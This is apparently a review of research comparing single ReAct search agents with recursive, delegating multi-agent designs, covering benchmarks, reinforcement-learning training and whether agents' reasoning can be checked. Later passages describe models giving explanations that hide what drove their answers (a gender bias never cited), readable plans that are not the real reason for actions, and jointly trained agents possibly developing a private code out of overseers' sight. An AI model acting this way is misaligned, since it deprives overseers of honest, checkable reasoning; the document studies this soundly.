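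Its examples seem to set DOLORES apart from those two. The team wrote five to ten for each benchmark, based on two or three invented tasks like the ones in it. When they removed the examples, the 32B version's score fell by 70% on average, to 4.1 on SynthWorlds, 11.3 on PhantomWiki and 13.9 on DeepSearchQA, all below plain ReAct. Scores were even lower when the team replaced the examples with written principles for splitting a task, because this model couldn't work out a good decomposition from instructions and needed one to copy.

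The baselines ReAct, CodeAct and Deep Research also had examples made for SynthWorlds and PhantomWiki. On DeepSearchQA and Oolong they used default prompts, while DOLORES used examples that its designers wrote for those benchmarks. On PhantomWiki, where each baseline had ten examples, DOLORES led by 11.7 points with the 32B model. This result is therefore stronger evidence than the Oolong result.

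### Stopping early and inventing facts

To find out why the baselines failed, the team took 2,166 tasks that DOLORES solved and at least one baseline didn't, all with the 32B model. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, labelled 78% of the failed runs as stopping too early and 45% as inventing facts. A run could have both labels.

In one PhantomWiki question, the agent had to name the friend of the daughter-in-law of a person with a given date of birth. ReAct found the person, Earle Coe, and read his page. The page listed a son but no daughter-in-law, and ReAct submitted an empty answer. DOLORES looked up the son, then his wife, and then her friend, who was the correct answer.

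In a SynthWorlds question, the agent has to find the "opposite" of the script used in an invented video game. CodeAct found the name of the script, Valtarian Glyphic Script, but didn't search for it. It reasoned that the opposite of a glyphic script is an alphabetic one and answered "Alphabetic Script". DOLORES searched for the script's name and found the answer, Valtaroscript.

This analysis can't show how often DOLORES itself stops early or invents facts, because it excludes every task DOLORES got wrong. The Earle Coe run is also weak evidence for recursion, since DOLORES made no sub-calls in it. DOLORES read one page after another and based each search on the last result, as a ReAct agent is supposed to do. The examples may have helped mainly by teaching the model to keep going.

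### Did DOLORES just use more tokens?

On average, DOLORES used 12.9 times as many tokens as the baselines, although each of its calls was much shorter. To check whether the extra tokens explained its lead, the team ran each benchmark's strongest baseline several times per question, until it had used at least as many tokens as DOLORES, and took the most common answer.

| Benchmark | Baseline | Runs per question | One run | Most common answer | DOLORES |
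|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthWorlds | CodeAct | 3 | 31.3 | 33.7 | 34.6 |
| PhantomWiki | CodeAct | 10 | 26.6 | 24.7 | 36.9 |
| DeepSearchQA | Deep Research | 3 | 15.5 | 15.9 | 24.1 |
| Oolong | RLM | 4 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 13.2 |

With equal tokens, the lead on SynthWorlds shrinks to 0.9 points, which is within the margin of error. The gap on DeepSearchQA is probably smaller than its row suggests, because Deep Research scored 23.0 in the main experiment but only 15.5 when the team reran it. The leads on PhantomWiki and Oolong remain.

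Voting is also a poor use of extra tokens for agents that stop too early, since they tend to stop early in every run. Xia and colleagues gained much more from repeated ReAct runs when they discarded the runs that gave up and voted among the rest. A stronger test would discard the CodeAct runs that gave up, or send CodeAct back to search when it returns an empty answer.

### A planner and a sub-agent on questions about code

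Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering*. They used 720 questions about 15 large Python projects. Each question typically requires an agent to find relevant code in several files and combine what it learns.

The ReAct agent could list files, read them, and search an index built in advance by cutting the code into pieces and turning each piece into a vector. The other agent had a planner that kept a list of tasks and could pass searches to a sub-agent with its own context. This design had no index and looked for exact words with file commands such as `grep`, as many command-line coding assistants do. The planner and the sub-agent always used the same model.

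Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers from 0 to 100, and a score of at least 70 counted as correct.

| Model | ReAct, correct | Planner, correct | ReAct, cost per correct answer | Planner, cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.4% | 42.8% | $0.21 | $0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.2% | 44.2% | $1.05 | $1.53 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3% | 39.7% | $0.18 | $0.86 |
| Qwen3-235B | 68.8% | 58.2% | $0.01 | $0.29 |
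| All four | 65.2% | 46.2% | $0.32 | $0.74 |

ReAct did better with every model, and the ranking stayed the same at any pass mark between 50 and 90. But much of the 19-point gap comes from Gemini 3 Flash. For the other three models, the average gap is 8.7 points. As a ReAct agent, Gemini 3 Flash scored 41 points higher than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, but with the planner it scored 3 points lower. This suggests that Gemini 3 Flash works poorly with this planner in particular, on top of any general weakness of delegation.

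The planner design did worse even though it used more input tokens than the other design with every model, and 22 times as many with Qwen3-235B. A shortage of tokens can't explain the result, though some of the planner's runs may have failed because they reached the limit of 80 steps or 15 minutes.

### How the hand-offs failed

Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 assign one cause to each of the 1,621 failed runs, and two of the researchers checked a sample of 400.

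| Cause of the failure | ReAct | Planner and sub-agent |
|---|---|---|
| The hand-off broke down | 0 | 414 |
| The search never found the right file | 338 | 242 |
| The agent answered after reading little or nothing | 114 | 59 |
| The agent read the right file but misreported it | 108 | 53 |
| The agent got stuck without answering | 18 | 134 |
| Tools returned errors | 53 | 88 |
| Total | 631 | 990 |

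A made-up example shows how the categories differ. Suppose the question is where a program uses its timeout setting. `settings.py` defines the setting, and `client.py` uses it. The planner asks its sub-agent to "find the timeout setting". The sub-agent correctly reports `settings.py`, and the planner answers that the program uses the setting there. Each call did something reasonable, but the planner's request to the sub-agent left out the word "uses".

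If an agent searched many times and never found `client.py`, that would be a search failure. If it opened `client.py` but named the wrong function, it would have misreported the right file. If it guessed `client.py` from the name of the setting and described code it hadn't read, it would belong in the third row.

Hand-offs caused 41.8% of the planner's failures. These failures were hard to notice because the agent still gave a fluent, confident answer in 91% of them. Sub-agents made 68.8% of all tool calls in the planner runs, and the planner received only their reports, so it could not easily catch the mistakes.

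Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a real case of the same problem. The lead agent gave its sub-agents short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. To fix this, Anthropic had the lead agent give each sub-agent a goal, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits on its task.

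The table also contains some evidence in favour of the planner, which had fewer search failures, fewer answers based on little reading and fewer misread files than ReAct. If every broken hand-off had led to an acceptable answer instead, the planner would have had 576 failures, slightly fewer than ReAct. That assumption is generous, because each run got only one label, and some runs labelled as broken hand-offs might have failed at the search anyway. Still, the comparison suggests that better hand-offs could remove a large part of the gap.

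*DAGent* (Liu, Sun and Tan, 2026) uses a more detailed hand-off. A coordinator sends out a small batch of subquestions, each to a ReAct agent. Every agent returns its answer with a short explanation, the main steps it took, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a list of doubts. The coordinator marks each result as successful, uncertain or not found. If a result is uncertain or not found, the coordinator orders another attempt with a different search, up to three attempts in total. It writes the next batch only after reading the previous batch's results.

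An agent normally receives only these short reports for the subquestions that its own subquestion depends on. If a report omits something the agent needs, such as the exact wording of a passage or a candidate that an earlier agent rejected, the agent can request that detail from the full transcript. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, agents made such requests in 22% of BrowseComp-Plus tasks.

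With the larger Qwen3-235B, DAGent scored 5.3 points higher than the strongest open-source baseline on BrowseComp-Plus, 5.8 points higher on GAIA and 2.0 points higher on xbench-DeepSearch. Liu and colleagues also compared DAGent, which plans subquestions in batches, with a version that planned them all at the start. Planning in batches was more accurate and used fewer tokens and tool calls. This fits the Lost Gravity example, where parallel splitting is a problem because the second subquestion needs a name that no call has found yet.

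### Two differences at once

The code study has a serious confound because its two agents differed in how they searched as well as in whether they delegated. The better result may have come from the index rather than the ReAct loop.

Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues reply that the difference in tools defines the two designs. In their view, a ReAct agent with planning and a sub-agent would be the planner, and a planner with an index instead of these would be a ReAct agent. Giving both agents the same tools would therefore make the two conditions the same.

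This is true of the planning and delegation tools but not of the index, since a sub-agent can search an index and a ReAct agent can use `grep`. Two more conditions, a ReAct agent with file commands and a planner whose sub-agent has the index, would have separated the effect of the index from the effect of delegating. The study shows which of two common packages worked better on these questions, which is what a developer choosing between them needs to know, but it is much weaker evidence about whether delegating hurts performance.

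It isn't clear that the index was the better tool. On BrowseComp-Plus, Cao and colleagues found that Codex with ordinary file commands beat a ReAct agent with a neural retriever by 16 points. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues tested code that didn't change, which suits an index. They also started a new session for every question, so the planner couldn't benefit from keeping its context short over a long session.

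### What happens when the token budgets match

In Anthropic's own comparison, a Claude Opus 4 lead agent that delegated to Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on an internal test of research questions. This is a relative gain on a private test, so it can't be compared with the scores above.

The token budgets probably differed widely. In Anthropic's usage data, single agents used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so multi-agent systems used nearly four times as many as single agents. Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance on BrowseComp, and it says multi-agent systems succeed mainly because they use enough tokens.

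*Recursive Language Models reduce context rot and 2.5× accuracy on BrowseComp‑Plus* (Tang, 2025) compared the two designs on only 20 BrowseComp-Plus questions, with the same keyword search for both agents. The ReAct agent answered 10% of the questions correctly, and the recursive model, whose sub-calls summarised the search results, answered 25%, a difference of three questions.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, matched the number of thinking tokens, which are the tokens a model may spend on reasoning before it answers. They begin with an argument from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full text available to a single agent, and M the messages that a team writes from that text. Then

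I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I(Y; C) measures how much C reduces the uncertainty about Y. The messages can't contain more information about the answer than the text they came from. A perfect single agent could therefore never do worse than the team, because it could write the same messages itself and answer from them.

The inequality doesn't establish which design works better in practice, because real models don't use their context perfectly, as context rot shows. It also applies only when both designs start from the same text. If sub-agents find pages that a single agent would have missed, the team has information that the single agent lacks.

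The experiment used four models on two sets of multi-hop questions, including the four-hop questions in MuSiQue. The single agent got the whole thinking budget in one call. In one of the team designs, a planner split the question into steps, separate calls worked on them in order, and a final call combined the results. In another, the calls worked on independent subtasks in parallel. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

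| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Steps in order | Subtasks in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 |

The single agent did better at every budget except the smallest, which was too small for any design to reason usefully. If anything, the budgets favoured the teams, because prompts didn't count towards them and a team has more prompts. A third team design, in which two models answered separately and then criticised each other, came closer to the single agent, with 42.0% at the largest budget, but it doesn't split the question.

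Tran and Kiela also examined the MuSiQue questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly with only one of the two serial designs, 124 with the single agent and 72 with the team. The team's reasoning named about twice as many people, places and things as the single agent's. This sometimes led the team to an answer that the single agent never considered, but more often the team drifted away from the question. In 23 of the 124 cases, the correct answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer.

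The single agent lost its advantage to the team working in sequence when Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the tokens in the text with random ones. It stayed ahead when they replaced 30%, and when they added irrelevant sentences on the same topic. The text with added sentences is the closest of the three to a search transcript full of useless pages, although real transcripts are far longer.

Because the models had no search tools in this experiment, it doesn't show whether splitting up the searching helps. It shows only that splitting up the reasoning of a four-hop question brings no improvement with the same amount of compute.

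### Which questions favour which design

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams on six kinds of task, using up to nine models. Both had the same tools and prompts. The team most like a recursive decomposer has a coordinator that divides the task among workers and combines their results. The table shows this team's score as a relative change from the single agent's.

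| Task | Single agent's score | Change with a coordinator and workers |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 31.8% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% |
| Planning in *Minecraft* | 56.8% | −50.3% |

Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of steps but not the number of tokens, and the team with a coordinator used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent. The results where teams did worse than the single agent are therefore more convincing than those where they did better.

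The financial questions are easy to divide among workers. One can read the news about a merger, another can read the company's official filings, and a third can assess the effect on its business, without waiting for one another. In the *Minecraft* tasks, each step changes what the next one can do. To make a wall, the single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. The team assigned the recipe to one worker, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although everyone could already see the inventory.

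Anthropic's example of a question that suits a team of agents is to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. Each company is a separate lookup, so sub-agents can search in parallel. The single agent searched slowly, one company at a time, and failed. The Lost Gravity question, by contrast, has only two short steps, which cannot run in parallel.

BrowseComp-Plus questions fall in between. Several agents can search for different clues at once, but the answer has to fit all the clues, and a page found for one clue may contain the information needed to solve another. This may be why the coordinator made almost no difference there. The best of the four kinds of team, in which the agents debated with one another and had no coordinator, did 9.2% better than the single agent.

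Kim and colleagues also found that teams of agents tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of the tasks. If that holds for newer models, delegation would help little on BrowseComp-Plus, where the best agents now answer over 90% of the questions. But the threshold is a rough guide at best, because it comes from a statistical model fitted to very different tasks.

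In Anthropic's product, the lead agent decides how many sub-agents to use, guided by rules in its prompt. Under these rules, finding a simple fact takes one agent and three to ten tool calls, a direct comparison may take two to four sub-agents, and complex research may take more than ten. Anthropic added the rules because early versions started as many as 50 sub-agents for simple questions.

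## Training models to search or to delegate

Most of the agents described so far get their method from a prompt or a scaffold, but training can build it into the model's weights. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) describes how this happened for search. Researchers first used prompts such as ReAct's, then fine-tuned models on example transcripts, which ReAct's designers had already tried on a small scale. Good transcripts are hard to collect in large numbers, so they turned to reinforcement learning, which needs only questions with known answers.

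### Rewarding the final answer

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a question, a program scores the attempt, and training changes the weights so that the choices made in better attempts become more likely. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, applied this to a loop much like ReAct:

1. The prompt tells the model to reason whenever it gets new information, to put any search query between two markers, and to put its answer between two others. It contains no advice on how to search.
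2. After each query, the scaffold inserts the top three passages. If the model writes neither a query nor an answer, the scaffold adds a sentence saying that the action was incorrect, and the model tries again.
3. The run ends with an answer or at the limit on actions. The reward is the answer's exact match score, 1 or 0.

Nothing in the reward depends on the queries or the reasoning. Training maximises

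E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the question, y is the transcript and r is the reward. The second term measures how far the trained model π has moved from the original model π_ref, and β sets how heavily this counts, so the model can't drift too far while chasing the reward.

The transcript y contains text from both the model and the search engine. Jin and colleagues excluded the retrieved passages from the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The model still reads the passages, but training adjusts only the probabilities of tokens that the model wrote. Without this exclusion, a correct answer would also make the model more likely to generate the text of the retrieved passages. The exclusion raised the average score over seven datasets from 34.3% to 43.1%.

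The table gives exact match for Qwen2.5-7B, with the same retriever throughout.

| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | Average of seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 29.9 | 23.5 | 5.8 | 30.4 |
| Interleaved retrieval, by prompt | 13.3 | 14.9 | 7.2 | 23.9 |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 24.2 | 27.3 | 8.3 | 27.6 |
| Search-R1 | 43.3 | 38.2 | 19.6 | 43.1 |

With only a prompt, the model did worse on average when it searched in a loop than when it searched once, so this small model apparently couldn't manage the loop until it was trained. The third row used the same training questions but no search tool, which shows that the gain didn't come just from practice with the questions and answer format. The training questions came from HotpotQA and a set of single-search questions, so the improvement on 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue shows that the training transferred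 to new datasets. The model also learned to search more often as training went on, although it wasn't rewarded for searching.

The gain was smaller for a 3-billion-parameter model, whose average rose from 27.0% with one search to 32.5%. Training on HotpotQA's short questions also does little to encourage repeated searching, which may explain why the 32-billion-parameter version of Search-R1 searched so little on BrowseComp-Plus.

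*ReSearch* (2025) used nearly the same approach at about the same time, also without any example reasoning for the model to imitate.

### A search agent of 2026

*Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes an open model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The company trained it with reinforcement learning on many kinds of task, including search, and rewarded correct results wherever a program could check them. As a single agent, the model scored 60.6% on BrowseComp and 77.1% on DeepSearchQA. Its BrowseComp score rose to 74.9% when the scaffold cleared old tool results with "discard-all", so long transcripts evidently still hurt its performance after training.

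The Kimi Team also rewarded short outputs, which is risky for search agents that already stop too early. The team found that models trained under a strict length limit couldn't make good use of extra tokens on hard problems later. It therefore alternated between training phases with and without a limit, and applied the limit only to problems the model already solved often enough. On an earlier Kimi model, this cut output by 25–30% with almost no loss of accuracy.

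### Which call was wrong?

A single reward for a whole run doesn't show which step deserves it. This is the credit assignment problem, and it exists even in one transcript. A common training method called GRPO runs each question several times and gives every token in a run the same value,

A = (R − mean) / standard deviation

where R is the run's reward and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all the runs on that question. If two of eight runs are right, every token the model wrote in those two gets +1.73 and every token in the other six gets −0.58. A run with ten good searches and one misread page is penalised for all eleven steps. If all eight runs fail, there is nothing to learn from the question.

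Over many questions, these errors partly cancel, because good searches occur more often in successful runs. Search-R1 mostly used a different method, PPO, which trains a second model to estimate at each point how well the run will go. This gives some credit to individual steps, but the second model must first learn to make these estimates. Jin and colleagues found that GRPO learned faster, but its reward collapsed after long training while PPO remained stable.

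A tree of calls makes the problem harder. Suppose the root asks a sub-agent "Who is behind Lost Gravity?" and gets back "Walibi Holland", the park where the roller coaster stands. It then asks a second sub-agent where Walibi Holland is based, gets back "the Netherlands", and gives that as its answer. The reward is 0, mainly because the root's first question was vague. The first sub-agent gave a defensible answer to that question, and the second did nothing wrong. Penalising all three calls equally would discourage the second sub-agent's correct search as well as the root's vague wording.

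In a single transcript, the same model writes each query and uses the result, whereas in a tree, whether a call did well depends on how another call worded the request and used the reply. But a tree has natural places to assign credit, because each sub-call has its own question and answer. A trainer could replace one answer, rerun the rest of the tree, and see whether the final answer improves, though the extra runs would take a lot of compute.

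*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 84 papers, benchmarks and systems related to training teams of agents. Zhang found only one that estimates how the result would have changed if a single message had been different, and none that trains the decision about when to stop. The survey is selective, so other methods may exist, but the lack of training on when to stop matters for search agents because they often fail by stopping too early.

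### Training only the root

Zhang and colleagues, who designed the RLM, trained small models to work as its root. They reasoned that any general model can already handle a leaf call, which is an ordinary request, but that writing code to examine the input and deciding when to start sub-calls are new skills. Training only on the root's turns also greatly reduces the amount of training needed, since one run can contain many sub-calls.

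In their first experiment, Qwen3-8B learned by copying a larger model:

1. Qwen3-Coder-480B worked as the root on 750 long-document tasks, with Qwen3-8B answering the sub-calls. This produced 2,250 runs.
2. The researchers removed runs that scored zero or ended after one turn, which left 1,072.
3. They made each turn of the root into a separate training example, with the history as input and the root's next output as the target, and dropped turns too long for the small model.
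4. A program corrected common mistakes in the RLM's commands. The larger model had misused one command for giving the final answer in 16% of turns and another in 13%.

Fine-tuning took 48 hours of processor time on H100 chips. The model's scores on the four main RLM benchmarks, which were unrelated to the training tasks, rose from low starting points by a median of 28% in relative terms. The model also finished more than three times as fast. Much of the improvement may come from making fewer mistakes with the commands rather than from splitting tasks better, since correcting those mistakes in the training data made a large difference by itself.

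The second experiment used reinforcement learning on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The task, from the MRCRv2 benchmark, is to find and reproduce particular passages hidden in a long text. The model trained on texts of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens with two hidden passages, and its score also improved on texts of 512,000 to a million tokens with eight hidden passages.

This is less surprising than it would be for an ordinary model, because the root never reads the whole text, and code that searches 64,000 tokens can search a million with few changes. Going from two targets to eight is more interesting. But apart from the BrowseComp-Plus questions among the four benchmarks, neither experiment tested whether training helps a model write a second subquestion that depends on the answer to the first.

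### Learning to branch and return

In *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained the whole agent, including the parts that do the delegated work. They gave a ReAct agent two extra tools. The `branch` tool takes a description and instructions for a subtask and starts a side thread. The `return` tool ends that thread with a message, and the scaffold then removes everything in the thread except the message.

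A branch starts with everything in the main thread, like a fork in Claude Code. Branches run one at a time and can't open branches of their own.

With the final answer as the only reward, the agent learned bad habits. It did long searches in the main thread, or finished a subtask and carried on with the next job inside the same branch. Sun and colleagues added three penalties, each aimed at particular tokens:

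- −1 for tokens in the main thread once it fills more than half the context limit, except in turns that open a branch.
- −0.2 for all tokens in a branch that went beyond its subtask, as judged by a small GPT-5 model.
- −1 for tokens in a failed tool call.

The formula adds the penalty to the run's reward and limits the total to between 0 and 1, then compares it with the other runs as GRPO does. In the earlier example with two right answers out of eight, a branch that strayed in a successful run gets +1.27 instead of +1.73, and an overlong main thread gets −0.58, the same as a failed run. But the penalties can't lower the reward for a wrong answer, which is already 0, so every call in a failed run still gets the same score, and the method separates good steps from bad only in successful runs.

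The experiment used Seed-OSS, a 36-billion-parameter model, with 680 BrowseComp-Plus questions for training and 150 others for testing. All the agents had the same retriever.

| Agent | Context limit | Before training | After training | Tool calls after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 32,000 tokens | 28.6% | 44.6% | 5.5 |
| ReAct | 327,000 tokens | 47.8% | 54.0% | 10.2 |
| ReAct with summaries | 32,000 tokens | 38.6% | 52.7% | 18.0 |
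| Branches, answer reward only | 32,000 tokens | 42.0% | 56.7% | 16.0 |
| Branches, with penalties | 32,000 tokens | 42.0% | 62.0% | 19.2 |

This is one of the better comparisons of the two designs, because both used the same model, tools and training questions. Branching scored lower than ReAct with a long context before training and 8 points higher afterwards, a difference of 12 questions out of 150. The trained branching agent also made nearly twice as many tool calls, so its higher score may come partly from searching for longer, as in the tests by Xia and colleagues.

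When training used only the answer reward, accuracy rose, but the average main thread grew from about 12,000 to 22,000 tokens and the agent finished fewer runs within its limits. With the penalties, the main thread shrank to about 8,000 tokens and the share of finished runs rose from 81% to 94%. The agent also opened about 33 branches when given 50 questions in a single prompt, although its training tasks had allowed at most ten.

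### Folding after the fact

A branching agent has to decide that something is a subtask before starting it. In *AgentFold*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained an agent that decides after doing the work which steps to group together. At every step, it writes its next action and an instruction for shortening its history. It can condense the latest step into a short note, or merge that step and several earlier notes into one. For example, it can replace five steps spent checking a candidate with one line saying that the candidate doesn't fit all the criteria, which keeps the finding but removes the pages that led to it.

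This avoids the hand-off at the start of a subtask, because the same agent does the work and writes the note. It makes no separate calls, so it is closer to ReAct with summaries than to recursive decomposition. Ye and colleagues trained their agent only by fine-tuning it on example runs, after finding that even strong models couldn't reliably produce the required format from a prompt. The agent, based on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, scored 36.2% on BrowseComp, and its context contained only about 7,000 tokens after 100 turns.

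Reinforcement learning is more complicated for an agent that summarises its history. A search query affects the next observation, but a summary replaces the history that every later step will read, so changes in the agent's summaries during training also change the input for all its other decisions. *FoldAct* (Shao, Miao and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by calculating separate losses for summary tokens and action tokens, and by adding a term that keeps the agent's behaviour with the shortened history close to its behaviour with the full one.

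### Kimi's agent swarm

Kimi K2.5 can also direct many sub-agents at once, with a maximum of 100 sub-agents and 1,500 total steps, according to the company. Zhang's survey, also based on company figures, reports 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps for the next version, K2.6.

The Kimi Team avoided much of the credit problem by training only the root, which it calls the orchestrator. The sub-agents were copies of earlier versions of the model, with fixed weights. The team treated their reports as observations during training, as Search-R1 treats retrieved passages. The root can learn to word its requests better or to rely less on a certain kind of report, but the sub-agents can't learn to write better reports.

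The reward had three parts:

r = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

r_perf scores the final result. r_parallel rewards starting sub-agents, because otherwise the root tended to settle into doing everything alone. But a root can collect that reward by starting many pointless sub-agents, so r_finish rewards subtasks that sub-agents complete. Both λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so that in the end only the result counts.

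The team also capped each run's "critical steps". For each stage, these are the root's steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent. If four sub-agents take 5, 5, 5 and 20 steps and the root takes one, the stage counts as 21 steps, although the agents took 36 in total. Starting a fifth sub-agent lowers the count only if it takes over some of the slowest one's work.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Single agent with discard-all | Swarm |
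|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | – | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own swarm test | 41.6 | – | 58.3 |

*Kimi K2.5* presents the BrowseComp result as a gain of 17.8 points, but the single agent gets most of that gain by deleting old results. The remaining 3.5 points are a better estimate of what the swarm adds, and even these may come from extra searching, since the limit on critical steps lets a swarm do far more work in total. The case for a swarm is stronger on WideSearch, where an agent has to collect many separate facts. The swarm needed at most a third of the single agent's time to reach the same score there, and sometimes less than a quarter.

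Sun and colleagues found no such benefit when they trained a version of their agent that could open several branches at once. It read 110 pages per BrowseComp-Plus question instead of 80 but scored 61.3%, about the same as before. They suspect that following one lead deeply helps more on these questions than following many.

Running many sub-agents at once doesn't necessarily save a proportional amount of time either. *SwarmBench* (2026) tested several models as orchestrators. Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved at least as much time with slightly fewer. Sub-agents that wait for each other or repeat work add to the count without speeding up the run.

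### The 2023 dispute about training and decomposition

In 2023, Paul Christiano, the lead author of the amplification paper, published a post about whether to share information on what language models can do. He argued in part that agents built from readable parts, each doing a task that people can understand, are comparatively good for safety. A commenter doubted that agents would stay that way.

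The critic expected end-to-end reinforcement learning, which rewards only the outcome of a whole task, to be the fastest route to capable agents. Elaborate scaffolds would then matter little, and the agents would be hard to audit. The critic also knew of no natural task on which handing a subproblem to a separate process beat a good prompt, but accepted Voyager, a scaffolded agent that plays *Minecraft*, as a good example when another commenter suggested it.

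Christiano thought end-to-end training would make "at most marginal differences" to performance. He expected the gap between immediate answers and answers that used chains of thought, tools or decomposition to keep growing. He also expected that even models trained by reinforcement learning would keep using steps that at least looked comprehensible, splitting tasks into comprehensible pieces and using tools made for people. He gave a 50% chance that decomposition with hidden context, in which each call gets only part of the work, would obviously help about as much as chain of thought does.

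Training produced large gains in both searching and delegating agents. The branching agent of Sun and colleagues initially scored below a plain ReAct agent with a long context, and reinforcement learning raised its score by 20 points. Search-R1 started with a search loop that performed worse than a single search, and training made it perform much better than one.

But trained agents still decompose tasks. Sun and colleagues' agent opened more branches as training progressed, and the Kimi Team used reinforcement learning to teach a model how to split tasks. The two sides had treated end-to-end training and readable decomposition largely as alternatives, but later systems combine them. These systems still write their queries, subtasks and reports in ordinary language, as Christiano predicted.

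The 50% prediction has no clear result. The RLM's gain from deeper recursion on OOLONG-Pairs with GPT-5 is comparable to some of the large gains from chain of thought. On multi-hop search, hiding context has improved scores by a few points in some tests and not at all in several others. Christiano had no strong view on complex decompositions unless context length was a serious limit, and they have helped most in those cases.

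The readable format is also weaker evidence for Christiano's view than it looks, because designers imposed much of it. Search-R1's prompt requires reasoning between markers, and a search engine needs queries in words. Kimi's orchestrator has to write instructions that sub-agents with fixed weights can follow, so it can't develop a private code with them. That constraint would weaken if the orchestrator and sub-agents trained together for long enough. A model can also write a readable plan that isn't the real reason for what it does next.

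## Whether people can check the reasoning

Both designs attracted interest partly because people can read their steps. The survey *A Desideratum for Conversational Agents* (2025) says ReAct's written reasoning makes agents easier to interpret. Ought recommended decomposition for a similar reason. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues argue in *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) that small, readable steps let people inspect and correct intermediate results.

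### Legible steps and faithful steps

Steps are legible if a reader can follow them, and faithful if they really produced the answer. Suppose a model guesses that the roller coaster Lost Gravity is German-made because many roller coasters are, then writes a chain of reasoning that identifies Mack Rides as the manufacturer. Every step is legible and true, but the chain isn't faithful because the answer came from the guess. The same guess could be wrong for another roller coaster, and the reasoning might look just as clear.

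*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explanations that leave out something that influenced the answer from those that cite something that didn't. In one example, GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job. It usually preferred whichever candidate was the woman, even when the genders were swapped, but its explanations cited skills and age and never gender.

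A reviewer can often check a factual answer without knowing whether the reasoning is faithful. If the retrieved pages show that Mack Rides made Lost Gravity and is a German company, they support the answer, whatever led the model to it. Faithfulness matters more when the evidence doesn't settle the answer and the model has to judge, for example, which of several candidates best fits the clues.

An agent's written thoughts affect what it does. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested small Qwen models as agents that manage log files, some of them locked. With their own reasoning, the agents never moved the locked file in the test. When given reasoning written for a version of the task in which the file was unlocked, one model moved it in 43 of 114 cases and another in 41 of 104. But in a simple grid world, *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found that an agent's preference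 among actions settles well before its reasoning ends. Some of the later text may therefore justify a choice the model has already made.

### The 2023 test of separate contexts

A model that writes a chain of thought has the whole question in its context, including anything that hints at an answer. It may be biased towards that answer from the start and write steps that lead to it. A separate call that gets only a subquestion can't slant its answer towards a conclusion that isn't in its context.

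Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested this idea with a model from the Claude 1.3 era and no search tools. One of their questions was whether Scooby-Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. The model answered such questions in three ways:

- **Chain of thought:** it reasoned step by step in one text.
- **Decomposition in one context:** it wrote subquestions and answered them in one text.
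- **Decomposition in separate contexts:** it wrote a list of subquestions, and a new call answered each one without the original question. The model could then put those answers into later subquestions. A final call got the original question with all the subquestions and answers.

In the third version, the call that estimated the size of a kangaroo's pouch didn't know that the question was about Scooby-Doo.

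No one can observe a model's reasoning directly, so the researchers used indirect tests. They cut the reasoning off after each step and asked the model for an answer. If it already gave its final answer after one step, it probably didn't rely on the later steps. They also inserted a mistake into one step, had the model continue from there, and counted how often the final answer changed.

Two other tests added a bias, either a user's suggestion of a wrong answer or worked examples in which the correct choice was always "A". The model's reasoning never mentioned either bias, so a drop in accuracy meant that something outside the stated reasoning had influenced the answer.

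| Measure | Chain of thought | One context | Separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a bias | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Reliance on the full reasoning (higher is better) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
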